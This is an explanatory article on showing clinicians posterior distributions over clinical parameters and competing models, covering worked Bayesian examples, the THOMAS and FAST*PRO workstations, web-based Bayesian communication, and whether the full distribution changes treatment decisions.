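# Showing clinicians posterior distributions over clinical parameters and competing models

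## What is a posterior distribution, and what could a clinician be shown?

A posterior distribution describes how probable each possible value of an unknown quantity is, given earlier knowledge and new data. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, which uses probability to measure certainty about unknowns. In medicine the unknown quantity might be how well a drug works, or how likely a particular patient is to die within six months. Clinical software usually reports a single best value. Since about 1990 researchers have built programs that show physicians the whole distribution, and some have proposed also showing how probable each of several competing models is.

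### Clinical parameters

A *clinical parameter* is an unknown quantity that is relevant to treatment, most familiarly a treatment's effect. *Introduction to Bayesian Statistics* (Gerß and Vonthein, 2025) uses the example of a trial in children of belimumab, a drug for the autoimmune disease lupus. Treatment succeeded in 28 of 53 children on the drug and 17 of 39 in the control group. The parameter is the odds ratio, which is the odds of success with the drug divided by the odds without it, so a value above 1 favours the drug. The odds ratio was 1.45 in these children, but nobody can observe its value across all such children.

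A patient's drug clearance is another example. It is the volume of blood plasma the body frees of a drug each hour. The right dose depends on it, because under a steady infusion the concentration settles at the infusion rate divided by the clearance. If a patient's clearance is 5 litres an hour, an infusion of 50 mg an hour leads to a concentration of 10 mg per litre. If the clearance is 3 litres an hour, the same infusion leads to almost 17 mg per litre. A doctor can measure concentrations in the blood but has to infer the clearance from them.

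A patient's risk is also a parameter, though it is easy to confuse with the event itself. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) lists deaths and heart attacks as outcomes, and a patient's probability of survival as a parameter. The outcome eventually becomes known, but the probability can never be observed directly.

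### One number, an interval, a curve

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with CRASH, an online calculator for people with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH gives a *point estimate* (a single best value) of 0.59 for the risk of death or severe disability within six months, and a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. A clinician who sees the interval learns that every value in it still means a high risk. If the interval around the same 0.59 were 0.081 to 0.891, the clinician would have reason to doubt whether the calculator is any use for this patient.

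Unlike an interval, a full distribution gives a probability to every value. Taylor, Puxty and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, contrast the statement that an event has a 60% chance with a curve running from 30% to 90%, higher near 60% than at the ends. Two curves can have the same end points but quite different shapes, which an interval doesn't show. An interval also leaves a clinician to guess how much probability lies beyond a value that matters, such as a risk above which surgery would be worthwhile.

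### A worked case: six responses in ten patients

Suppose a team is testing a new drug for a disease in which each patient either responds or does not. The parameter, written θ, is the response rate among all such patients. Similar drugs have worked in about 30% of cases, and the team uses this as a rough guide in choosing a *prior distribution*, which describes how probable each value of θ is before the new data come in. The team picks Beta(3,7) from the beta distributions, a convenient family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable numbers. Its height at θ is proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁶, and its mean is 3/(3 + 7), or 0.30. This prior carries about as much weight as data from ten earlier patients, three of whom responded.

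Ten patients then take the drug, and six respond. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result under each possible value of θ. It equals 210 × θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six patients from ten. If the true rate were 0.3, six responses in ten would occur about 4% of the time, and if it were 0.6, about 25%. The data therefore support 0.6 over 0.3 by a factor of almost seven.

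By Bayes' theorem, the *posterior distribution* is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Multiplying θ²(1 − θ)⁶ by θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ gives θ⁸(1 − θ)¹⁰, which is Beta(9,11). The same result comes from adding the 6 responders to the first number in the prior, Beta(3,7), and the 4 non-responders to the second. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* gives this rule in general form. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* describes the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean. Here it is 9/20, or 0.45, halfway between the prior's 0.30 and the trial's 0.60 because each counts for ten patients.

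The total area under the curve is 1, so the probability that θ lies in a given range is the area over that range. The probability that the drug works in more than 40% of patients is the area to the right of 0.4, which is 0.67. The table gives this probability for three rates. Its last column uses a flat prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every rate as equally probable beforehand.

| Response rate exceeds | Before the trial, Beta(3,7) | After the trial, Beta(9,11) | After the trial, flat prior |
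|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The same reading applies to harms. In the 2010 guidance, the FDA statisticians start from a prior with a 0.38 probability that the serious adverse event rate is above 0.4. After one event in ten patients, that probability drops to 0.04.

### The trouble with priors

The last two columns of the table come from identical data but give very different probabilities that the drug works in more than half of patients (0.32 and 0.73). Ferguson (2021), in *Bayesian interpretation of p values in clinical trials*, describes the need to choose a prior as both an advantage and a drawback. It lets outside knowledge into the analysis, but experts may differ about a drug, and a prior that reflects one person's belief makes the result partly subjective. The FDA statisticians report that Bayesian methods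 are usually less controversial when the prior is based on data, such as earlier trials, than when it is based mainly on opinion.

More data weaken the objection. Had 60 of 100 patients responded, the two priors would have given posterior means of 0.57 and 0.60, a difference few clinicians would care about. Taylor and colleagues mention an argument that a trial is not yet conclusive if changing the prior changes its result. By that standard the ten-patient trial settles very little, and a clinician who saw only the 0.45 could not know that.

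The choice of prior affected the decision to license belimumab for children. Two earlier studies in adults had given a pooled odds ratio of 1.62, and the question was how far that evidence applied to children. Gerß and Vonthein show that with a prior giving equal weight to the adult evidence and a nearly uninformative distribution, the probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1 is 97.4%, just below the customary threshold of 97.5%. The trial's investigators, in consultation with the regulator, repeated the analysis with weights on the adult evidence from 5% to 95%, and the result met the threshold at weights of 55% and above. The investigators and the regulator agreed that a weight of 55% was plausible, and the drug was licensed for children.

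### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

A *credible interval* holds a stated share of the posterior probability. For Beta(9,11), the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.67, with 2.5% of the probability cut off at each end. If one accepts the prior and the likelihood, there is a 95% probability that the response rate lies in that range. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) defines credible intervals in the same way. *Confidence intervals*, an article for doctors, also covers another version, the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability.

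A confidence interval, used in conventional statistics, differs from a credible interval. In a 95% confidence interval, the 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if investigators repeated the experiment endlessly and calculated an interval each time. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. Taylor and colleagues observe that clinicians often read a confidence interval as though it were a credible one.

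Reading a confidence interval as a credible interval sometimes makes little difference. If six of ten patients respond, a standard confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from 0.31 to 0.83, and the credible interval from a flat prior has the same limits to two decimals. The two intervals differ when the prior includes earlier knowledge. For belimumab, the confidence interval from the children alone is 0.63 to 3.33, while the credible interval is 0.99 to 2.18. The credible interval is narrower because it also uses data from adult patients, so a reader who relies on its precision has to accept that those data are relevant to children.

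Misreading a p value does more harm. A p value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the treatment had no effect. Ferguson considers a trial with 683 patients in each arm, a 20% prior probability that the drug has an important effect, and optimistic assumptions about the size of that effect. If the p value is exactly 0.05, the probability of an important effect is then only 54%.

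### Doubt about the rate, and luck in the patient

Everything so far concerns *parameter uncertainty*, which is doubt about the true value of θ. Data from more patients would reduce it. *Outcome variability* is the spread of results between patients, and it remains even when θ is known exactly. A clinician who knows that a drug works in exactly 45% of patients still can't be sure whether the next patient will respond.

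The *predictive distribution* combines the two and gives the probability of each future result. If the drug's response rate were known to be 0.45, the chance that between two and seven of the next ten patients respond would be 95%. Using the whole posterior, Beta(9,11), the chance is 89%, because the rate could be well above or below 0.45. For a single patient, the predictive probability of a response is the posterior mean, 0.45, however wide or narrow the curve. This complicates the case for showing clinicians the curve, since most of them treat one patient at a time.

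People easily confuse the precision of an estimated average with the spread of individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three randomized experiments on how people read graphs of scientific findings. They argue that scientists' habit of showing mainly the precision of an estimate can lead to sizable misperceptions, even among experts. A narrow curve around an average effect can make individual outcomes seem more predictable than they are.

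A population's response rate can also differ from an individual patient's chance of responding. A response rate of 0.45 could describe a population in which everyone has a 45% chance, or one in which half the patients have an 80% chance and the rest 10%, and a trial that reported only the total would look much the same in either case. *A Decision-Analytic Model for Using Scientific Data* (Lehmann, 2013, a reissue of a 1990 paper) therefore uses separate parameters for the patient and the population. Its example is a 55-year-old woman who has just had a heart attack, and whose doctor is considering metoprolol on the basis of a trial in southern Sweden. The doctor could use evidence from middle-aged women only, which is more specific to her but scarce, or from middle-aged adults of both sexes, which is plentiful but less specific. Either way, the posterior for the population's death rate is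 an intermediate step towards the posterior for her own risk of death, which may be a good deal wider.

### Competing models

All these calculations assume a model. *Competing models* are sets of assumptions that fit the same data about equally well but predict differently. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, built a series of models of ten-year cardiovascular risk from the records of 3.8 million English patients, progressively adding predictors such as calendar year and region. By the usual measure, the models ranked patients almost equally well (0.86 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect). But women whose risk was 9 to 10% under the simplest model mostly had risks between 4.4 and 16.3% under the fullest one, on both sides of the 10% at which English guidance recommends a statin. An interval calculated within one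 model does not reflect this disagreement. Bayes' theorem applies to models as well as to parameters, so an analyst can give each candidate model a prior probability and update it with the data.

### The software, and the question

A *decision-support system*, such as CRASH, is software that turns patient data or research evidence into information for a clinical decision. A *statistical workstation* is an interactive program in which the user enters data and assumptions and sees the resulting distributions, so a physician who doubts the prior can change it and see how the posterior changes. Lehmann wanted both to display distributions over models as well as parameters. *End-User Construction of Influence Diagrams for Bayesian Statistics* (Lehmann and Shachter, 2013), a reissue of a paper from the early 1990s, describes a working example, THOMAS, which ran on a Macintosh II. It let physicians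 analyse a published trial, and its main output was posterior distributions.

Three decades later, most risk calculators still print one number. Riley and colleagues want that to change, partly because a model built on too few patients can give estimates that look as firm as those from a good model. They also take seriously the argument that a risk of 0.3 already expresses uncertainty about whether a patient will be among the 30 in every 100 who die. Adding uncertainty about the risk itself may confuse or frighten people without changing what anyone does.

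## How did the first physicians' statistical workstations work?

Physicians read trials to decide what to do, but many can't follow the statistics. *A Bayesian Computer-Based Approach to the Physician's Use of the Clinical Research* (Lehmann, 1991) cites a survey that asked 250 Danish physicians nine questions on basic statistical concepts. The median score was 2.4, and even those who said they understood every term had a median of only 4.1. Lehmann, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, blamed the methods as well as the physicians. A p value, for example, gives no recommendation for a particular patient. His remedy was THOMAS, a program named after Thomas Bayes that took a physician from a published trial to a treatment recommendation.

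### A session with THOMAS

The thesis uses the Swedish trial of metoprolol, with about 700 patients in each group, as its running example. Within three months of a heart attack, 5.7% of the patients assigned to metoprolol had died, against 8.9% of those assigned to placebo (p = 0.012). However, 19% of the metoprolol group did not receive the drug, and a careful reader would wonder how much that affected the result.

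THOMAS couldn't read the article, so the physician had to enter everything. The physician first entered the names of the two drugs and judged how much extra life expectancy would make up for metoprolol's side effects, cost and inconvenience. Lehmann called this smallest worthwhile effect the *pragmatic difference*, and in the example it is six months. The physician then chose the trial's design and outcome from menus, which offered only a two-arm randomised trial and death, respectively. Lehmann estimated that these restrictions left THOMAS applicable to 0.3% of the medical literature, though to the part that academic physicians found most influential.

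Before any results were entered, THOMAS prompted the physician for a prior on the death rate under each drug. The physician could give a mean and standard deviation, a confidence interval, or how many earlier patients' data the belief was equivalent to. A "total ignorance" button, used for both drugs in the example, gave an analysis close to the conventional one.

The physician entered the results on a *patient-flow diagram*, a tree of boxes like those in many trial reports. Each box represented a cohort, a group of patients with the same history in the trial. Clicking a box opened a keypad for entering the numbers of patients and deaths.

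From these entries THOMAS calculated that life expectancy was 1.04 years longer with metoprolol, and it recommended the drug because the gain was more than six months. The physician could then look at the posterior distributions of the two death rates, centred on 5.8% and 8.9%, and at the probability that metoprolol's rate was lower (about 0.99, by a rough calculation). Lehmann made looking at these optional.

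### From a diagram of patients to a statistical model

Behind the patient-flow diagram was another diagram that the physician never had to see. Lehmann and Shachter describe it as an *influence diagram*, a network whose nodes stand for unknown quantities, data and decisions. Arrows show which nodes depend on which. THOMAS arranged the death rates in it at four levels:

- The population level held the death rate among all such patients if they took the drug.
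- The study level held the rate behind the deaths in this particular trial, including deaths among patients who stopped the drug.
- The effective level held the rate that the trial's records would show, allowing for mistakes about who had died.
- The patient level held the rate for the physician's own patient.

THOMAS initially treated the rates at all four levels as equal, so the results of a trial without problems applied directly to the patient. Each concern about the trial removed one of these equalities.

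THOMAS checked edits against a *cohort-state diagram*, which listed the conditions a cohort could be in and the changes allowed from each. For example, if the physician had marked a cohort as lost to follow-up, the program blocked any attempt to enter its deaths, because by definition the investigators did not know them. An allowed edit ran a *construction step*, a small routine that updated the patient-flow diagram and the influence diagram together. If the step created a new basic quantity, THOMAS prompted the physician for a prior on it, using a name built from familiar phrases, such as "the mortality rate for patients who withdrew from therapy." A physician could therefore build a fairly elaborate statistical model by clicking on groups of patients.

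### Patients who withdraw

Withdrawn patients stop following the trial's protocol, but the investigators still know whether they died. Suppose the physician marks 131 of the metoprolol patients as withdrawn. The construction step splits the cohort in two and turns the study rate into a mixture:

study rate = (1 − α) × metoprolol rate + α × baseline rate

Here α is the withdrawal rate, about 0.19, and the baseline rate is the death rate under ordinary care. If withdrawn patients died at the placebo rate of 8.9%, a study rate of 5.7% would imply a rate of about 5% in those who took metoprolol, since (5.7 − 0.19 × 8.9)/0.81 is 4.95.

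After correcting for the withdrawals, THOMAS estimated the rate at 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Without the correction, it estimated 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The corrected rate is lower because untreated patients no longer dilute the drug's effect. It is also much less certain because the program has to infer it through two other uncertain quantities. A beta distribution with the corrected mean and standard deviation is equivalent to data from only about 50 patients, although the group had almost 700.

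The correction assumes that patients who stayed on metoprolol were typical. If the sickest patients withdrew, those who remained were healthier than average, and part of their low death rate is not due to the drug. THOMAS let the physician use the prior on the baseline rate to express a belief that withdrawn patients did worse, but the program still used the death rate among those who stayed as the rate for the whole population.

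Other problems with a trial led to similar changes in the model:

| Problem | Change to the model | Extra quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Patients switch to the other drug | Study rate mixes the two drugs' rates | Share who switched |
| Patients withdraw | Study rate mixes the drug's rate and the baseline rate | Share who withdrew, baseline rate |
| Patients take the drug irregularly | As for withdrawal, but these patients get the drug's rate for part of the time | Share who were irregular, part of the time they complied, baseline rate |
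| Investigators lose track of patients | Study rate mixes the rates in patients followed and lost, with data only on those followed | Share lost, their death rate |
| Records misstate who died | Effective rate differs from study rate | Chance of recording a death correctly, chance of recording a survivor correctly |

The physician could save each version as a separate analysis and compare the results. THOMAS therefore showed rival models, but not how probable each one was. Lehmann thought a complete Bayesian treatment of models was impossible in practice because it would require a prior for every conceivable model and every parameter in each. He instead had the physician choose the model based on what they knew had happened in the trial.

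### Shortcuts in the calculation

In the ten-patient example, a beta prior and a count of responders combined by addition into another beta distribution. This doesn't work for a mixture, because a death in the metoprolol group could belong to either of the mixture's parts. Lehmann kept beta priors and treated them as independent of one another, which isn't always plausible. A physician who thinks the trial's patients were unusually ill, for example, should expect more deaths under both drugs.

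THOMAS searched for the *posterior mode*, the combination of values at which the posterior distribution is highest, by moving uphill in steps. Methods of this type estimate the spread from how sharply the distribution falls away from its peak. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of basic parameters, so doubling them takes about eight times as long, which mattered on a Macintosh of the period.

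The shortcut works well when the posterior is roughly symmetrical. For the Beta(9,11) distribution, a simple version gives 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.12, while the exact mean and standard deviation are 0.45 and 0.11. It works less well for lopsided distributions. A beta distribution with the mean and spread of the corrected metoprolol rate peaks near 2.5%, just over half its mean of 4.5%, so a physician who saw only the peak would think the drug much better than it is.

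The life expectancy calculation relied on a cruder assumption, that the patient's risk of dying stays constant for life. Life expectancy is then t/(−ln(1 − θ)), where θ is the death rate over a study of length t. The trial's three-month death rates give about 4.2 years on metoprolol and 2.7 years on placebo. This difference of 1.5 years is larger than the 1.04 years in the thesis, presumably because the session used different inputs. Deaths after a heart attack are concentrated in the early weeks, so these life expectancies are much too low, and the estimated gain from the drug could be badly wrong too. Lehmann acknowledged that life expectancy should ideally reflect the patient's age, sex and disease.

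### Why clinical significance replaced statistical significance

THOMAS compared the expected gain in life with the pragmatic difference, because a drug that works may still not be worth taking. A conventional reader of the metoprolol trial would only compare the p-value of 0.012 with 0.05 and conclude that the drug works. Under THOMAS's rule, the physician should choose the new drug if the expected lifespan on it, minus the pragmatic difference, is higher than the expected lifespan on the control drug. A patient who would need two extra years of life to put up with the side effects should therefore decline metoprolol, even though the same data could lead another patient to accept it.

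Physicians already talked about clinical significance, but the concept was vague. Judging it was left to intuition, according to the Grantome grants database's summary of a research project that produced several of Lehmann's later papers. The project planned to survey how much physicians differ in these judgments.

Lehmann accepted the standard result from decision theory that only the mean of the posterior matters for choosing between the drugs. Its width matters for deciding which study to do next. THOMAS needed the whole distribution to calculate expected life, but the physician could then choose a drug using two numbers, without opening the graphs.

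### FAST\*PRO

Hasselblad and Eddy developed FAST\*PRO in the same period for a different kind of user, the analyst. It was associated with Eddy's *Confidence Profile Method*, which combines several studies into one estimate to support a treatment policy. The analyst first tabulates the studies, with their treatments, patients, outcomes and likely biases, and then either builds an influence diagram that links the evidence or applies ready-made formulas to adjust for the biases. The program produces a posterior curve for each study and one for the combined evidence, so the analyst can see which studies pull the combined estimate up or down.

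THOMAS took from Eddy's textbook its formulas for withdrawal and the other departures, but Lehmann and Shachter point out that FAST\*PRO had no equivalent of the patient-flow diagram to shield its users from the statistics. Those users were mostly specialists who didn't need one. The method also often advised priors that carry almost no information, which suits a policy that many people must accept, but Lehmann wanted individual clinicians to enter what they knew.

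### Bayesian communication

THOMAS required the physician to retype the trial's data. The Web made it possible to divide the work between publisher and reader, a design Lehmann called *Bayesian communication*. Lehmann and Wachter (1996), in *Implementing the Bayesian Paradigm*, proposed that the publisher's server hold the likelihood, the reader supply the prior, and a small program downloaded to the reader's browser combine them. The design treats the likelihood as the same for all readers, while the posterior depends on each reader's prior. Lehmann and Nguyen (1997) presented the idea to a clinical computing audience in *Bayesian Communication of Research Results over the World-Wide-Web*, and Lehmann and Goodman (2000) called it "a clinically significant paradigm for electronic publication".

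Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo, with a standard error of 2. If the likelihood is normal, the server needs to store only those two numbers. One reader's prior has a mean of 2 mmHg and a standard deviation of 2. The program averages the prior mean and the trial estimate, weighting each by one over its squared standard deviation, and gives this reader a posterior mean of 4 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Another reader also expects 2 mmHg but is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 10, and gets a posterior mean of 5.8 with a standard deviation of 2.0. If both consider 5 mmHg the smallest worthwhile effect, the probability that the drug achieves it is 24% for the first reader and 67% for the second, and both figures are correct given each reader's prior.

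*Web-Based Bayesian Communication* (Lehmann, Barshay and colleagues, 2004) describes a later version that handled trials reporting percentages, such as the share of patients who recover. A panel of clinicians who read and write research reports helped specify this version.

| | BayesApplet, 1996 | Web-based Bayesian z-test, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Two groups, normally distributed outcome | Two groups, outcome as a percentage |
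| What the reader supplies | A prior, which can be drawn on a graph | Smallest important difference in percentage points, choice of model, then a mean and level of certainty for each parameter |
| Calculation | Java program in the reader's browser | BUGS, a general Bayesian program, behind the web page |
| Output | The reader's posterior, in several formats | Posterior distributions, and how they change as each prior mean and certainty varies |

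The 2004 version let readers choose a model that started from what they knew best. A physician with a good idea of how many patients recover without treatment could state a prior for that rate and another for the drug's absolute or relative effect. Others could start from the rate on the new drug, or from the absolute difference alone. The steps that Lehmann and colleagues list don't cover withdrawals or crossovers, so readers had to take the published data at face value, a problem THOMAS was meant to avoid.

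### What the designers hoped for, and what priors cost

The project's hypotheses were that academic readers would understand a trial better with Bayesian communication than with conventional measures, find it more useful, and get more help with decisions. Another question, according to the project's summary on Grantome (2002), was whether these gains would be worth the mental effort. The project planned to randomise up to 200 readers to find out. *Physicians' Bayesian Behavior with Online Bayesian Communication* (Lehmann, 2007) reported a trial with 49 clinicians.

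The evidence from THOMAS itself is limited and doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. Lehmann and Shachter report that a small number of clinicians used it as intended and found the tasks familiar. Some disliked how they had to move between screens, though they found the patient-flow diagram self-evident. In his thesis, Lehmann thanks four people for acting as subjects, two of whom sat on his thesis committee.

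Stating priors was the hardest part of using these workstations. Lehmann conceded that physicians are not skilled at this, and in his own example he avoided the problem by assuming total ignorance about deaths after a heart attack, which he admitted was probably not true of any physician. A flat prior, the usual way to express ignorance, makes a three-month death rate of 80% as probable as one of 8%. More careful analyses also need more priors. The basic analysis of the metoprolol trial needs two, and allowing for withdrawals in both groups raises that to five by adding a baseline death rate and two withdrawal rates.

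A more basic problem is that the reader usually knows the result already. THOMAS required physicians to give their priors before the data, but a physician who has just read that metoprolol patients had fewer deaths can't easily recall what they thought before. A dishonest physician could also choose a prior to reach a conclusion already in mind. Lehmann answered that the prior is on record, so a colleague can challenge it, and that a physician who used a different prior for a similar patient would have to explain why.

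Chaloner, Church and colleagues (1992) also described a way to obtain priors for trials using graphs, in *Graphical Elicitation of a Prior Distribution for a Clinical Trial*. Much more recently, *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* still lists mental burden and a lack of practical tools among the reasons why few trials use formal methods to collect experts' priors. It proposes working backwards from the conclusions that experts imagine drawing after a trial. A stated prior can also help the reader. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020) asked 4,800 people for a prior, showed them new data, and tested two aids, an analogy about uncertainty and a picture of the posterior predicted from the person's own prior. When the data sample was fairly small, both aids brought people's revised beliefs closer to what Bayes' theorem prescribes. The second aid is close to what THOMAS and Bayesian communication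 gave their users, though the participants judged simple percentages and did not choose treatments.

Newer programs have taken over most of these functions. Spiegelhalter's BART software used Bayesian methods to analyse clinical trials, and a project listed on Grantome planned to rebuild it in a form that was easier to use. BayesianOpinionator, a web app from Systems Forecasting, combines a prior belief with a trial's result, and JASP, a free statistics program, calculates probabilities for competing models. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) provides an app that calculates the probability that an effect exceeds a value the user picks. The app doesn't accept the user's own prior, although the paper highly recommends informative priors in practice. None of these tools seems to have a patient-flow diagram, the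 part of THOMAS that its users found easiest.

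## When does the full distribution change the right decision?

Lehmann, who designed THOMAS, accepted that a physician who has to choose a treatment now needs only the mean of the posterior distribution. If that is right, a well-calculated mean would serve the patient as well as the full curve for that choice. The result follows from how benefits and harms combine into a threshold.

### Where a treatment threshold comes from

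A *treatment threshold* is the risk above which treating should do more good than not treating. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, derive it from four utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each possible result is for the patient. There are four because the patient may or may not be going to have the event, such as a cancer or a death, and the clinician may or may not treat. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves someone who would have the event. The harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves someone who would not. If the patient's risk is p, the expected gain from treating is

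D = p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is zero when p equals H/(H + B), so that is the threshold. Pauker and Kassirer published the argument in 1975.

Suppose a man considering a biopsy for prostate cancer values finding a cancer 19 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary biopsy. With H = 1 and B = 19, his threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The calculation also works backwards, so a guideline panel that recommends aggressive treatment after a heart attack when the risk of death exceeds 2% is implicitly judging the benefit to be 49 times the harm.

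The same formula covers a treatment that prevents the disease outright, with B equal to the loss from the disease minus the burden of the treatment. *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2018) works through this case separately. People weigh the disease and the treatment differently, so the right threshold varies between patients. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) points out that guidelines nevertheless tend to use one threshold for everybody. One American guideline suggests considering a preventive drug when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. That threshold implies a benefit about 59 times the harm, and many women would put the ratio higher or lower.

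### Why the spread drops out

The formula for the expected gain can also take this form:

D = (B + H) × (p − threshold)

This is a straight line in p, so its average over any distribution equals its value at the mean. The mean risk is therefore the only feature of the distribution that affects the expected gain.

Suppose two men both have the threshold of 0.05 and a mean risk of 0.06. The first man's risk is known to be 0.06, while the second man's is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.11. Measured in units of the harm from one unnecessary biopsy, the first man's expected gain from a biopsy is 20 × (0.06 − 0.05), or 0.2. The second man's gain is −0.8 if his risk is 0.01 and 1.2 if it is 0.11, which also averages 0.2. Both should therefore have the biopsy.

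The second man's fear of the higher figure does not give the spread any further role in the decision. He will either have cancer or not, and he never experiences a risk of 0.11 as such. If he dreads cancer more than most men do, his B is larger and his threshold is lower, so the calculation already includes his dread.

Showing the spread could even lead to a worse choice. Suppose a third man's risk has a 70% chance of being 0.02 and a 30% chance of being 0.16. A clinician who learns that his risk is probably below the threshold might well advise against a biopsy, even though his mean risk is 0.062 and he has more to gain from a biopsy than either of the others. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's distribution lies on each side of the threshold, as a prompt to look for more information. Using that share to decide on the biopsy itself can lead to the wrong choice.

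Some clinicians might prefer to treat only when the whole interval lies above the threshold. That rule also favours one option, not treating, however bad a missed cancer would be. Dominitz and Manski note that confidence intervals play no part in the decision theory that the statistician Abraham Wald developed from 1939 to replace hypothesis tests.

Gerds and Kattan (2021), in *Medical Risk Prediction Models*, also see limited use for confidence intervals around predicted risks, mainly because they are hard to interpret. Riley and colleagues cite them and Kattan (2011) for the objection that adding a second layer of uncertainty to a risk is often a needless complication.

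The argument is mathematically sound, but it assumes that the mean is correct, that the clinician can't learn more before choosing, and that patients have no reason to care whether the odds are known.

### The mean has to come from the distribution

Most calculators put the patient's characteristics into a fitted equation with one best value for each coefficient, rather than computing the mean of the patient's risk distribution. Riley and colleagues describe a man with a biopsy threshold of 0.05. The equation gives him a risk of 0.051, so he should have the biopsy, but the mean of his risk distribution is 0.047, so he should not.

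The two figures can differ because logistic regression, the usual type of model, adds up the effects of the predictors on the log-odds scale and then converts the total to a risk with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the best estimate of a patient's log-odds is −2.94, which is a risk of 0.05, and the true value is equally likely to be one unit higher or one unit lower. The two possible risks are then 0.125 and 0.019, and their average is 0.072, well above the 0.05 from the equation. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on the log-odds scale, the mean is always higher than the equation's figure when that figure is below 0.5, and lower when it is above 0.5.

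In the biopsy example, by contrast, the mean is below the fitted equation's risk of 0.051, so the S-shaped curve can't be the whole explanation. Converting log-odds to risks doesn't change their order, so a distribution centred on the fitted equation would have a median of 0.051, but the median of this man's distribution is 0.043. Riley and colleagues produced the distribution by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many resampled copies of the data, and most of the refitted models evidently gave him a lower risk than the original did. The curve then raised the mean above the median, but only to 0.047.

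The decision depends on why the refitted models gave lower risks. Models fitted to modest amounts of data tend to make low risks too low and high risks too high, and refitting to resampled data can repeat this bias. If that happened here, the original 0.051 was too low. The textbook bootstrap correction would raise the estimate to about 0.06, and the man should have the biopsy after all. The mean is a better guide than the equation only if the distribution fairly describes what is known about his risk.

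The effect of the curve is easier to see in an example from Sadatsafavi and Riley. They fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to data from 500 patients, 27 of whom had died, and applied it to "Sam", a 61-year-old. They repeated this with four priors on the effects of the predictors.

| Prior | Risk from the equation | Mean risk | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (no pull) | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.011 to 0.085 |
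| Jeffreys (mild pull of predictions towards 0.5) | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Log-F (pull of effects towards zero, strength set by the analyst) | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.014 to 0.090 |
| Gaussian (pull of effects towards zero, strength set by the data) | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019 to 0.099 |

Sadatsafavi and Riley consider 0.04 a plausible threshold for this decision. Switching from the equation to the mean adds 0.004 in every row, which brings Sam up to the threshold in two of them. Switching priors moves the mean by as much as 0.012, so a clinician who insisted on the mean but didn't ask about the prior would miss the larger problem.

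Sadatsafavi and Riley also measured how much patients would gain overall. They drew samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 from the 40,830 heart attack patients in the GUSTO-I trial, fitted models to each sample, and tested them on the patients left out. They compared *net benefit*, which is the share of patients a model correctly selects for treatment minus the share it selects unnecessarily, with the unnecessary share weighted by the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, using the mean instead of the equation raised standardised net benefit by 19.5% for models fitted to 500 patients and by about 4% for models fitted to 1,000. In a second set of simulations with invented data, the mean did slightly worse than the equation at the highest of three thresholds.

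For an individual patient, the gain is usually tiny. The equation and the mean lead to different choices only when the risk is close to the threshold, where the two options are almost equally good. If the man in the biopsy example has a true mean risk of 0.047, the expected net harm of a biopsy is 20 × 0.003, or 6% of the harm of one unnecessary biopsy.

A harder problem with the mean is that the model may be wrong. Dominitz and Manski judge a model and threshold together by their *maximum regret*, the most welfare that patients could lose because the decision-maker didn't choose the best option, across all the states of the world the decision-maker thinks possible. Maximum regret falls to zero as data accumulate if the model is correct, but usually doesn't if the model is wrong. In their computations, patients had one characteristic with four possible values, and wrong models did badly when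 risk could vary with it in any way. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls as the characteristic rises, wrong models often did nearly as well as the correct one, but only with a suitable threshold. The threshold that follows from a patient's values can therefore be a poor one to use with a wrong model, and a posterior calculated within that model wouldn't reveal the problem.

The biopsy example is a good reason to calculate the distribution, but none of this requires a clinician to see it. The screen could still show one number. Sadatsafavi and Riley point out that a developer can store the model's coefficients with their covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the coefficients are and how their errors are related. Software can then calculate a patient's mean risk as a weighted sum of 20 to 30 terms. A developer can even fit a second equation that approximates the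 mean.

### When a test is worth having

A clinician can often order a test before choosing, and then the spread does matter. Let D be the net benefit of treating, as before, and let E stand for the average over its distribution. The *expected value of perfect information* is

E[max(0, D)] − max(0, E[D])

The first term is the average result for a clinician who learns the true value of D and treats only if it is positive. The second is the result of making the best choice today. The difference is the most any further information could be worth.

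Suppose D has a normal distribution with a mean of 1. If its standard deviation is 1, the chance that treating is a mistake is 16%, and perfect information is worth about 0.08. If the standard deviation is 3, the chance of a mistake is 37%, and perfect information is worth about 0.76. A clinician who has to choose today should treat in both cases, but a further test could be worth about nine times as much in the second.

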